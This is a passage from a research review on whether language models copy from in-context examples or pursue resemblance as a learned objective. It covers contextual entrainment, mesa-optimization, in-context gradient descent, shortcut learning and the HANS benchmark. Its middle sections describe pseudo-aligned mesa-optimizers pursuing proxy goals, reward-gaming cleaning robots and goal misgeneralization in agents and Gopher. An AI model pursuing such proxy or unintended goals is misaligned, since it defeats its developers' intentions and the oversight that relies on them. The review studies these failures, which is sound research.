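With random examples, the second score fell steadily, so the models were learning to ignore their context. Similar examples gave the lowest first score of the three methods and the highest copying score, although copying rose only mildly and not in every case. Mixed training kept the first two scores high while the copying score fell.

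The copying probe is deliberately unnatural, since no real prompt pairs every sentence with the wrong translation. Malu and colleagues call it a stress test, and it does not measure how often a model copies in normal use. One of the displaced translations is also the correct answer, so a model that ignored the examples and translated well would get some credit for copying.

Blind copying can also happen with an ordinary prompt. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on similar examples, was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into Tamil. It instead copied, word for word, the translation of an example about a fire at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison. The two English sentences had little in common except the word "Iraq". The model trained on mixed examples at least tried to translate the right sentence.

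Mixing one example that is similar to the question with unrelated ones helps because copying then lowers the loss only if the model compares the inputs and copies from the right example. If every example is similar to the question, the model can often do well by copying from any of them, so training does little to teach it to check which one matches. If no example is similar, copying never helps and the model learns to ignore the examples.

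One variation supports this explanation. When Malu and colleagues made a paraphrase available for every training sentence and always chose the most similar examples, the model did well with close examples but much worse without them. The evidence for mixing close and distant examples within one prompt is weaker. A simple mix of prompts with only random examples and prompts with only similar ones did as well as the full method without its paraphrases, perhaps because the "similar" examples already differed in how close they were.

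### Copying in larger models

Researchers can also measure copying in a trained model by adding text to its prompt and recording how its predictions change. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give more probability to text that has already appeared in its prompt.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put an unrelated word, such as "Calculator", before an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and measured how much this raised the word's score as the next token. The boost grew from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. When they instead added a false statement, that the capital of Germany is Munich, the boost for "Munich" fell with model size, from 9.69 to 2.30. Larger models were better at resisting false claims but more prone to repeating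 irrelevant words. The Pythia family showed the same pattern, but both families date from 2023.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied the effect of whole sentences on 26 mostly newer models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters simple factual questions, such as which country Tokyo is in. Average accuracy was 74.1% with the question alone, 55.9% after a true but irrelevant sentence such as "Paris is part of France", and 46.5% after a false sentence about Tokyo itself. The drop after the irrelevant sentence is more informative, because deference to the user could explain the drop after the false one, while a fact about Paris gives no reason to change an answer about Tokyo.

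Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced the effect of the irrelevant sentence. The sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7% before instruction tuning, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% after it.

Model size had less effect. On a set of opinion statements, including a sentence in the prompt raised its average log-probability per token by 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 3.35 in one about fifty times larger. For false factual sentences, the increase grew slightly with model size. This is hard to reconcile with the fourfold fall that Kukreja and colleagues found, although they measured single tokens in older models.

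The boost for statements that were not in the prompt but had a similar topic or style roughly doubled from the smallest models to the largest. Liu and Chu interpret this to mean that small models rely more on copying tokens, while large ones rely more on broader resemblance. If so, evidence about exact copying in small models may be of little use for determining which features count as resemblance in large ones (premise 4).

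Liu and Chu also looked for the attention heads responsible. Switching off the 2% to 4% of heads they selected cut the average boost from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Without the selected heads, accuracy after an irrelevant sentence rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the question alone fell by 2.3 points. This is causal evidence for premise 2 in models of a practical size, because a small part of the network produces much of the copying and the model can answer most questions without it.

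### Repetition loops

A model's context includes its own output, so copying can lead to more copying. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an account in which induction heads come to dominate the output and lock the model into a pattern. Şahin and colleagues' experiment fits this account. When the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model continued short passages, it often began to repeat itself early, and an automated judge rated 84% of its continuations as not fluent, while the HAPAX model did better.

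Researchers disagree about how much repetition loops come from repetitive training text and how much from the network itself. In earlier experiments, GPT-2 models repeated more after training on more repetitive text. But Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, found large differences between models with the same training text. He made each model continue from random starting points, always choosing the most probable next token and keeping only the last two tokens as context. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starting points, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a similar model. Adding nine tokens of context can change such results greatly, so they are weak evidence about normal use.

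Loops have become a practical problem again with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open reasoning models problems from a mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and a version with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had learned from. The smaller model looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones.

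Pipis and colleagues explain loops without assuming that the model favors similar text. Suppose that in the training text the right next step follows 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. If the model cannot distinguish the right step from four others, it spreads the 70% evenly and gives each step 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so a model that always picks the most probable option goes back every time. Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a path-finding puzzle with these probabilities, and it got stuck in this way. Loops are therefore poor evidence that a model favors similar text, because they can also occur when it cannot identify the right next step.

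However, the longer real models loop, the more confident they become that the loop will continue. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the puzzle by replacing about one training example in a thousand with one that only looped. The model's early predictions barely changed, but once it had begun to repeat itself, the probability that it would return to the start again rose towards 1. Without those rare examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

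## Whether the model is pursuing similarity as an objective

Evidence that language models copy from their prompts is equally consistent with a habit of copying and with premise 3, the claim that a model pursues resemblance as an objective. Distinguishing them requires a definition of "objective" under which regular behaviour alone does not count as having one.

### Optimizers and their objectives

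Most of this debate uses the definitions in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself, although the person who designed it did.

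Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is a learned objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is whatever objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, so finding an objective that fits a model's behaviour does not show that the model pursues it.

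The system in the worked example is an optimizer under this definition because it scored each candidate and picked the highest. An attention head is a less clear case, because it selects which positions to read from rather than which output to produce. A language model's last layer scores every possible next token by its probability, and resemblance affects that score only to the extent that the earlier layers cause it to.

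A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. An agent that tries to reach doors and one that tries to reach red things would earn the same reward in those mazes, but not in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Proxy alignment is the kind of pseudo-alignment in which the learned objective is a proxy for the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate two special cases with a cleaning robot:

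- **Side-effect alignment:** pursuing the proxy also achieves the training objective. A robot that maximizes how often it sweeps a dusty floor will leave floors clean, until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.
- **Instrumental alignment:** achieving the training objective is a means to the proxy. A robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors, until it finds that a potted plant holds more dirt.

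In the general case, some third factor raises both the proxy and the training objective during training.

A model that pursued similarity to its examples would be proxy-aligned. The general case fits it best, because neither similarity nor correctness causes the other. Both result from following the pattern in the examples, as long as the pattern holds. Either special case could also describe the model. If it simply picked the most similar item from a short list, being right would be a side effect. If it had to work out the answer in order to write something similar, being right would be a means, and copying "Paris" would correspond to emptying the potted plant.

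Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect a model to pursue a proxy. A model with a good proxy does not have to work out what will serve the training objective each time it runs, because that was settled during training. Similarity would be an easy proxy for a transformer to compute, since transformers already compute dot products in every layer.

Behaviour in training can't reveal which objective a model has. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical arguments, not examples from trained language models, so they left open whether training on text produces optimizers at all.

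### One step of gradient descent

Some of the best evidence that training can produce something like an optimizer comes from the algebra of attention. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of example inputs and outputs, (x_i, y_i), and a query x, all of them lists of numbers. One way to predict the query's output is to fit a linear rule, y = Wx, where W is a table of numbers. The squared error of this rule on the examples is

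L(W) = ½ Σ_i |W x_i − y_i|²

Gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training, repeatedly changes W a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a step size of η, one step changes W by

ΔW = −η Σ_i (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

If W starts at zero, the term W x_i vanishes, so after one step W = η Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ. The prediction for the query is then

Wx = η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

This is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the query. It is also the formula for linear attention, a simplified form of attention that uses the dot products directly as weights, without exponentiating them or making them add up to 1. The example inputs are the keys, and the example outputs are the values.

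For instance, let the true rule be y = 2a + b for an input (a, b). The examples are (1, 0), with output 2, and (1, 1), with output 3. The query is (0, 1), so the correct output is 1. The query's dot products with the two example inputs are 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, the prediction after one step is 0.5 × (2×0 + 3×1) = 1.5. After a second step it is 1.0, and later predictions settle at that value.

Now replace the squared error with a plain measure of similarity, the dot product between the rule's predictions and the example outputs:

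S(W) = Σ_i y_i·(W x_i)

The direction that raises S fastest is Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ, whatever W is. One step from zero therefore gives the same W as before and the same prediction, 1.5. An observer who saw only this formula could not tell whether the layer was lowering squared error, raising similarity, or doing neither. Statisticians use similarity-weighted averages of this kind, known as kernel smoothing, without gradient descent.

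The two objectives produce different predictions only from the second step onward. A second step on S doubles the prediction to 3.0, because S doesn't penalize overshooting, while a second step on squared error corrects it to 1.0.

Even if a layer were raising S, premise 3 would not follow. S measures how well the rule fits the examples by comparing its predictions for them with their actual outputs. It does not compare the final answer with the example answers. A rule that fitted "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" well could still give "Madrid" for Spain. S also differs from cosine similarity, which is undefined at the start, when the prediction is a list of zeros.

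### What small transformers learn

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a single linear attention layer can carry out this step, then checked whether training finds it. Each prompt held ten examples of a new random linear rule, with ten numbers in each input and one in each output. After training, the layer's predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent, even on inputs larger than those in training. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, apparently because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps.

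Anyone can rewrite any linear attention layer, even one with random weights, as a gradient step from zero on squared error by treating its keys as inputs and its values as outputs. The match is informative only because, as von Oswald and colleagues found, training made the keys correspond to the example inputs and the values to the example outputs, so that the step fitted the rule in the prompt.

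However, they had trained the models specifically to solve regression problems. In a second study, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained models only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item was a list of numbers that a hidden rule computed from the previous item, and the rule changed from sequence to sequence. In some versions the model saw only part of each item, and in others the rule was nonlinear.

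To fit the rule by gradient descent, a model needs pairs of consecutive items, but it receives the items one at a time. The researchers found that the first layer learned to copy the previous item into the current position, much as previous-token heads do in language models. The later layers then behaved like a gradient-based procedure that fits a rule to the pairs by reducing squared error. Nobody programmed this procedure or rewarded it directly, but it arose because it helped the models predict the next item.

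Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied a very simple case, a one-layer linear model whose weights start in a convenient arrangement. They proved that training converges to a model that performs exactly one gradient step on squared error if the first items of the sequences meet a certain condition. For example, the condition holds if their coordinates are independent and identically distributed, with an average of zero and finite moments. Without such conditions, the trained model generally does something else.

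They also proved that the learned optimizer can fail. If the first items come from a standard normal distribution, its single step does not recover the hidden rule, and the model predicts the wrong next item. Training can thus produce a recognizable optimization procedure that is too weak to reach the answer.

In all three studies, which used synthetic numbers, the best-fitting objective was squared error. The models reduced this error partly by using similarity between inputs, but none selected answers for their resemblance to earlier ones.

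### Layers with a built-in objective

More recent work uses the link between attention and optimization to design new layers. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes many existing layers as fitting a function to the keys and values in the context, then applying it to the query. According to the paper, linear attention performs worse than it could because it ignores the overlap between keys. In the numerical example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, so a single step counts the shared part twice.

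In this account, ordinary attention, which uses the exponential, corresponds to taking a local average, but only if queries and keys are normalized. When they all have the same length, their dot product is cosine similarity times a constant. Some transformers are therefore designed to compute something close to cosine similarity in every layer, but only to choose which positions to read.

*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) coined the term "attentional bias" for the internal objective a layer uses to fit its memory of the context. The paper found that most existing designs use either dot-product similarity or squared error. It derives linear attention from the dot-product objective, while von Oswald and colleagues derived it from squared error. Both derivations are correct because a single gradient step from zero is the same under either objective.

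An internal objective of this kind comes from the architecture. *Test-time regression* and *It's All Connected* describe what a layer does because of how its designers built it, and *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) likewise attributes the fitting to "the very structure of the recurrence". *MesaNet* (2025) takes the idea furthest, with language models whose layers solve a squared-error problem at every token. In one comparison, such a model averaged a perplexity of 21.47 over six collections of text, slightly better than the 21.87 of a model with a form of linear attention. So some language models contain an explicit optimizer, but people chose both the optimizer and its objective.

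A model may not depend on the objective its designers build into it. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied layers that update a small internal network by gradient descent as they read, supposedly to memorize which value goes with which key. They reversed the direction of the update, so that it made the memory worse, and retrained the models from scratch.

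| Task | Measure | Normal update | Reversed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | perplexity (lower is better) | 16.43 | 16.19 |
| Image classification | accuracy | 79.34% | 79.61% |
| Generating new views of a scene | image quality in decibels (higher is better) | 25.94 | 25.85 |

Performance hardly changed. Liu and colleagues explain that the rest of the network adapts by flipping the sign of the values. In the formula for one gradient step, replacing η with −η and every y_i with −y_i leaves the prediction unchanged.

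In another experiment, ordinary trained models took extra update steps while running, which lowered the internal loss but made their output worse. This is weaker evidence than the reversal experiment, because the other weights had adapted to the usual number of steps. The reversal experiment shows that a network can contain an objective in its code, and compute that objective's gradient at every step, without needing to improve it. A formula in a trained transformer that merely resembles optimization is even weaker evidence of an objective.

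### The dispute over what counts as an optimizer

Critics of the gradient-descent results doubt that they reveal much about real language models. The models studied are small, many use linear attention, and the match with plain gradient descent is looser in networks closer to those in common use. The tasks also differ. The examples in a regression prompt contain everything needed to find the rule, whereas those in "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Spain:" mostly indicate which question to answer, and the model must already know the capital of Spain. It is not obvious how to turn the second task into a problem gradient descent could solve.

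Defenders can reply that von Oswald and colleagues claimed little more than this in the first study, where they expected their findings on linear attention "to only explain a limited part of a complex process". The second study also showed that training on prediction alone can produce a gradient-based procedure that nobody specified. This makes a learned optimizer in a language model more plausible, but it does not show that one exists, and it is not evidence about cosine similarity in particular.

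A second criticism is that the trained layers should not be called an "optimizer". A general-purpose optimizer can take any function and look for inputs that improve its value. The trained layers have the gradient of squared error fixed in their weights, and no part of them could be swapped to make them reduce absolute error instead. On this view, an optimizer must be able to take a different objective. Otherwise every program would count as an optimizer, and so would the bottle cap, because one can always invent a function that is highest when a thing does exactly what it does.

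Defenders of the term point out that Hubinger and colleagues did not require an optimizer to be able to take a new objective, and that a procedure limited to lowering squared error is still optimizing. Some critics would go further and reserve "optimizer" for systems that weigh real-world consequences, but that would exclude gradient descent, which is a clear case of optimization. The ability to take a new objective also comes in degrees. A network might switch between three objectives depending on the prompt or a single internal number, and nobody has a principled rule for how much of a network can change before it counts as a different one.

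A single gradient step may not meet even the 2019 definition, because it does not compare alternatives and contains squared error only implicitly, through the error's gradient. Networks that refine a solution over many layers fit the definition better. For premise 3, requiring an exchangeable objective is more useful as a test than as a definition. If a model pursues similarity to its examples, something inside it must determine which texts count as the examples, and changing that should make the model pursue similarity to other texts.

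Modern chat models can clearly optimize in the sense that a user can ask one for five drafts and then for the draft closest in wording to a sample, or the one furthest from it. *What is inner alignment?*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, similarly describes a model that reasons step by step about an optimization task as using a learned optimizer. But the user supplies the objective in these cases, so they show that a model could pursue similarity, not that it does so when nobody asks.

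### Misreading the goal of a prompt

Leike's essay also describes how a model could learn the wrong objective from the examples in a prompt. It starts from meta-reinforcement learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Suppose the system receives a reward in training but sees only observations, never the reward, while it works on each task. To do well, it has to learn which observations go with reward. Leike calls the system inwardly misaligned if the reward function it has implicitly learned differs from the intended one on a new task.

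A prompt with examples can be a task of this kind. The examples are like earlier attempts at the task, and the model has to infer from them what a good answer is. If developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at following such prompts, the model may learn to infer a goal and plan towards it. On an unusual prompt, it might infer the wrong goal and pursue it competently.

A similarity objective would be one such mistake. Given "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo.", the model would infer "write a short place name like these" when the user meant "name the capital". Either goal could lead to "Madrid" for Spain, but the mistaken one could lead to "Nauru City" for Nauru. Leike explains how this could happen but does not report a case in a language model. The explanation is most relevant to models trained with reinforcement learning, since next-token prediction alone does not reward a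 model for reaching a goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, take a different approach and define goals by behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained model meets three conditions in a new setting:

1. It is capable of doing what its designers intended, meaning that a little extra tuning or a better prompt would get it to.
2. It does not do so.
3. Its behaviour fits some other goal that would also have done well in training.

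The third condition separates goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure, where the model simply stops working. The definition does not require search or an internal representation of a goal, so a habit can satisfy it. (Experiments with video games and mazes, in which agents learned to pursue the wrong feature, are standard examples.)

In one of Shah and colleagues' cases, an agent in a simulated world earns rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often has a partner that knows the order, and it learns to follow that partner. When the researchers replace the partner with one that always goes to a wrong sphere, the agent keeps following and does far worse than an agent that moves at random, although it can observe its own negative rewards. Following the partner was a good proxy in training because the partner was always right, just as resemblance is a good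 proxy when the examples fit the question.

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher's task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, asking the user for the value of any unknown. The prompt explained the task and gave ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. They then tested expressions with zero, one, two and three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. At each turn, they measured the probability that Gopher would ask a question or give an answer.

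Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, cases the examples had not covered. When there were no unknowns, it asked an unnecessary question. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. According to DeepMind's summary, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), Gopher always asked at least one question before answering. This behaviour fitted the goal "ask something, then answer", although Gopher's instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables.

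Resemblance to the examples explains part of this. The first reply in every example was a question, so a text predictor was likely to produce one too. But if Gopher had followed the examples' layout completely, it would have produced two questions every time. Instead, the number of questions varied with the number of unknowns, except when there were no unknowns. Gopher seems to have partly learned the task while also strongly predicting that the first reply would be a question. It could do both without having resemblance to the examples as an objective.

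Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples, including this one, to show misgeneralization, so the results do not indicate how often it happens. Gopher dates from 2021, and a current model might well answer 8 immediately. The case does establish that a few examples can make a capable model behave as if it had the wrong goal, without any change to its weights.

### What would show a similarity objective

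No study found so far shows that a language model has learned cosine similarity to its examples as an objective. The closest results are a gradient-based procedure that reduces squared error on synthetic numbers, layers with objectives built in by their designers, and behaviour consistent with an unintended goal.

Convincing evidence that the model is pursuing similarity would have to include an internal measure of how closely a possible continuation resembles the examples. Researchers could look for this measure by training a simple classifier or regression on the model's activations, using prompts where the continuation most similar to the examples is wrong, as with Nauru. Because a model can represent a quantity without using it, they would also have to change the measure directly and check that the model's choices change to match.

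Further experiments could separate an objective from a habit:

| Experiment | A habit of copying | A similarity objective |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model compare more candidate answers | Much the same errors | Answers grow more similar to the examples, even when they become less accurate |
| Switch off the heads that copy | Answers resemble the examples less | The model finds other ways to resemble them, such as a very typical answer |
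| Replace the model's internal record of the examples with that of other texts | Perhaps some copied words from the new texts | The model searches for answers that resemble the new texts |

The second experiment has to be run without further training, because training could itself produce a substitute, as it did when Şahin and colleagues penalized one form of copying. The model's own objective, if it has one, would have to produce the substitute while the weights stayed fixed.

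Researchers would also have to rule out ordinary prediction, which can favour repetition too. They could use a prompt that makes repetition unlikely, such as a list of countries, each with a different capital, followed by one more country. A good predictor would avoid the earlier answers, while a model that pursued similarity would still tend towards copies or near-copies.

Showing that the quantity is cosine similarity in particular would take one more experiment. Researchers could change the lengths of the internal vectors that represent a candidate and the examples, but not their directions. This would alter a preference based on the dot product but not one based on cosine similarity.

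## Why training favours surface features over the intended ones

Premise 4 is that surface features determine what counts as resemblance more than meaning does. So far the evidence for it has come from embedding models. Researchers can test it more directly by training a model on data where a surface feature and the intended feature agree, then giving it cases where they differ.

### When the training data fit two rules

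Suppose two features of a text, A and B, both match the label on every training example. In a list of capitals, A might be "a short place name" and B "the country's capital". A model that answers by A then fits the training data as well as one that answers by B, as with similarity and correctness. Only a case where A and B disagree, such as Nauru, can distinguish the two models.

When a rule based on a surface feature and a rule based on the intended feature give the same training loss, researchers call the problem underdetermined. Which rule the network learns then depends on its bias, meaning whatever in its design, starting weights and training procedure makes one rule easier to reach than the other. In real text, the two features usually disagree in a few cases. The more accurate rule then has a lower loss, but only by the amount those cases contribute.

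A prompt can be ambiguous in the same way. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studied in-context examples whose labels fitted two features equally well. GPT-3 tended to label texts by sentiment rather than topic. Sentiment and topic both concern meaning, so a learner's bias need not favour surface features. Stating the intended feature in an instruction helped models use it, especially instruction-tuned ones.

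### Predictive features and available ones

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer. Its availability, or extractability, is how easily a model can get it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two separately. They trained small networks on inputs of 100 numbers, which they built from an intended feature z_c and a shortcut z_s:

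x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are random directions, and α_c and α_s set how large each feature is in the input. The intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. Increasing α_s adds no information about the label, so the best possible classifier would give the same answers.

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The bias towards larger features was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear ones. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, was also tested with the colours of a circle and a square as the two features. It relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more of the image, even when that colour was less predictive.

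The worked example had the same weakness, since halving the weight of form changed the answer about Nauru.

Availability matters in language models too. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes an earlier finding about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. How easily the model could extract a feature beforehand and how much evidence the new data gave for it predicted how much the fine-tuned model relied on it. The paper found a similar bias towards more extractable features in reinforcement learning.

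Predictivity and availability are not fully independent. In experiments reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose.

### Ranking the features of text

In 2026 a group of researchers tested which of two text features a model learns when both fit its training data equally well. They chose 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, hedged or confident wording, normal letters or all capitals, and lying or accuracy. These formed 663 usable pairs. For each pair, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on passages where the two features always agreed.

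In one contest, every training passage labelled X was Spanish code and every one labelled Y was English prose. The test passages were Spanish prose and English code, so the model had to classify them either by language or by the presence of code. It classified them by language. The researchers also trained on the opposite pairing, English code against Spanish prose, which brought the total to 1,326 contests.

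They scored each contest by the log-odds with which the model sided with feature A over feature B, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. Giving each feature a single number, its strength s, was enough to predict most of the scores:

score(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

To test the formula, which works much like chess ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs. They repeated the test with probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations without changing its weights, and were right for 96.5%.

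Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters, as in "l33t"), which both affect nearly every word of a passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the model had trained on emotional passages containing lies and truthful unemotional ones. Given an unemotional passage about the tides in which every sentence was false, it chose the "unemotional" label at odds of about 270 to 1. Of these results, the low rank of lying is the most relevant to premise 4, because the target here is a correct answer.

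For probes, a short calculation explains the ranking. Take the average of the model's activations over a passage, and measure it from the midpoint between the two classes. Suppose that Spanish shifts this average by a vector a and English by −a, while code shifts it by b and prose by −b. Spanish code then lies at a + b and English prose at −a − b. A simple probe scores a passage by its dot product with the direction from one class to the other, a + b. Spanish prose lies at a − b, so its score is

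(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

If |a| is 3 and |b| is 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5. This is positive, so the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. Whichever feature moves the activations further wins, regardless of what anyone meant the probe to learn. (Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks. These probes may differ because of their strong regularization, which makes it costly to rely on a feature with a small effect.)

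Fine-tuning results matched this calculation less closely. The two methods' rankings of the 37 features had a correlation of only 0.63. For example, a single planted string can have little effect on the average activations but still be easy for a fine-tuned model to detect, perhaps because attention can pick out one telling token.

The researchers also tried naming the intended feature, for instance by telling the model to classify each passage by how many specific figures it contained. With fine-tuning, this shifted the model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had previously favoured another feature. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, this worked even when the intended feature was lying. Results with probes hardly changed, which suggests that the instruction changed the model's answer but not its representation of the passage.

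A small additional test comes closest to the case of similarity to in-context examples. The researchers put the passages and their labels in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Over 32 pairs, the ranking again correlated at about 0.63 with the one from fine-tuning, but the margins were about a sixth as large. A model of this size can also barely learn to classify from examples in a prompt.

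Assigning each feature a single strength does not fully predict which one a model will learn. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were roughly equal in strength, about 40% of the training runs produced a model that used neither and gave nearly every passage the same label.

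AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though they are about 80% confident in the overall account. Their main worry is the quality of the passages, which other language models wrote.

### Word overlap as a shortcut

An earlier experiment, reported by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs written by people paid online, has 392,702 training examples. The researchers suspected that models trained on it learn a crude measure of similarity, answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

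The rule ignores word order. By word counts, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" have a cosine similarity of 1.00, yet neither implies the other. But in the MNLI training data, the rule is right in 2,158 of the cases where it applies and wrong in 261. Those exceptions make up less than 0.1% of the training data, so learning to handle them would barely lower the loss. About half of them have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could handle those with another shortcut, answering "no" whenever it finds such a negation.

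McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS by generating 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. Every pair satisfies the overlap rule, but the right answer is "yes" for only half of them. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when the answer was "yes", but they mostly scored below 10% when it was "no", where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

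The test is not easy for people either. Paid volunteers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the volunteers did about equally well when the answer was "yes" (75%) and when it was "no" (77%), so they were not following the overlap rule.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on new MNLI examples, but from 0% to 66.2% on the subject and object swaps in HANS. Runs with almost the same accuracy on familiar data had learned different rules, which is an example of underdetermination. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which the runs that relied on overlap and those that did not ended up in separate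 basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

BERT might have failed because it does not represent who did what to whom, or because it represents this but does not use it, since MNLI rarely requires it. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested these explanations by swapping the subject and object of existing sentences and adding a few of the resulting examples to MNLI. BERT scored 53% on the subject-object swaps in HANS with 101 of these examples, and 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training set. Its accuracy on MNLI did not fall.

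BERT also improved on sentence types that the researchers had not added, such as some sentences with relative clauses, where accuracy rose from 33% to 83%. So it could already represent much of the relevant grammar and mainly needed training examples that rewarded using it. But accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13% even with 1,215 added examples, perhaps because BERT did not represent passives well in the first place.

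A cue can also correlate with the right answer in the data without the model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to remove a suspected cue from sentence pairs while preserving their logical relation, then measured how much the tested model's prediction changed. They tested ten cues from MNLI, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, on six. In sentiment classification, the method found cues that correlated with the labels, but the model relied on none of them.

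### Newer models on the same test

BERT still fails HANS after training on MNLI. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, measured an accuracy of 52%, with BERT answering "yes" about 95% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82% on HANS without being trained on the task or shown any examples, compared with 91% on MNLI. A model can therefore largely avoid the overlap rule, at least when it has not been trained on data that reward the rule.

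Small models do much worse. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a recent Google model, scored 52.3%. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, and the one with 8 billion parameters never got above chance on HANS. Either guessing or the overlap rule could produce a score near chance, so these results show only that the models had not learned the intended rule.

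Madaan and colleagues also tested fully pretrained Llama and Mistral models that had not been instruction-tuned. On most inference tests, including HANS, the models did poorly without examples in the prompt, but a single example helped a lot, and larger models did better. The researchers found almost no HANS text in the training data they checked, so memorization probably doesn't explain good scores.

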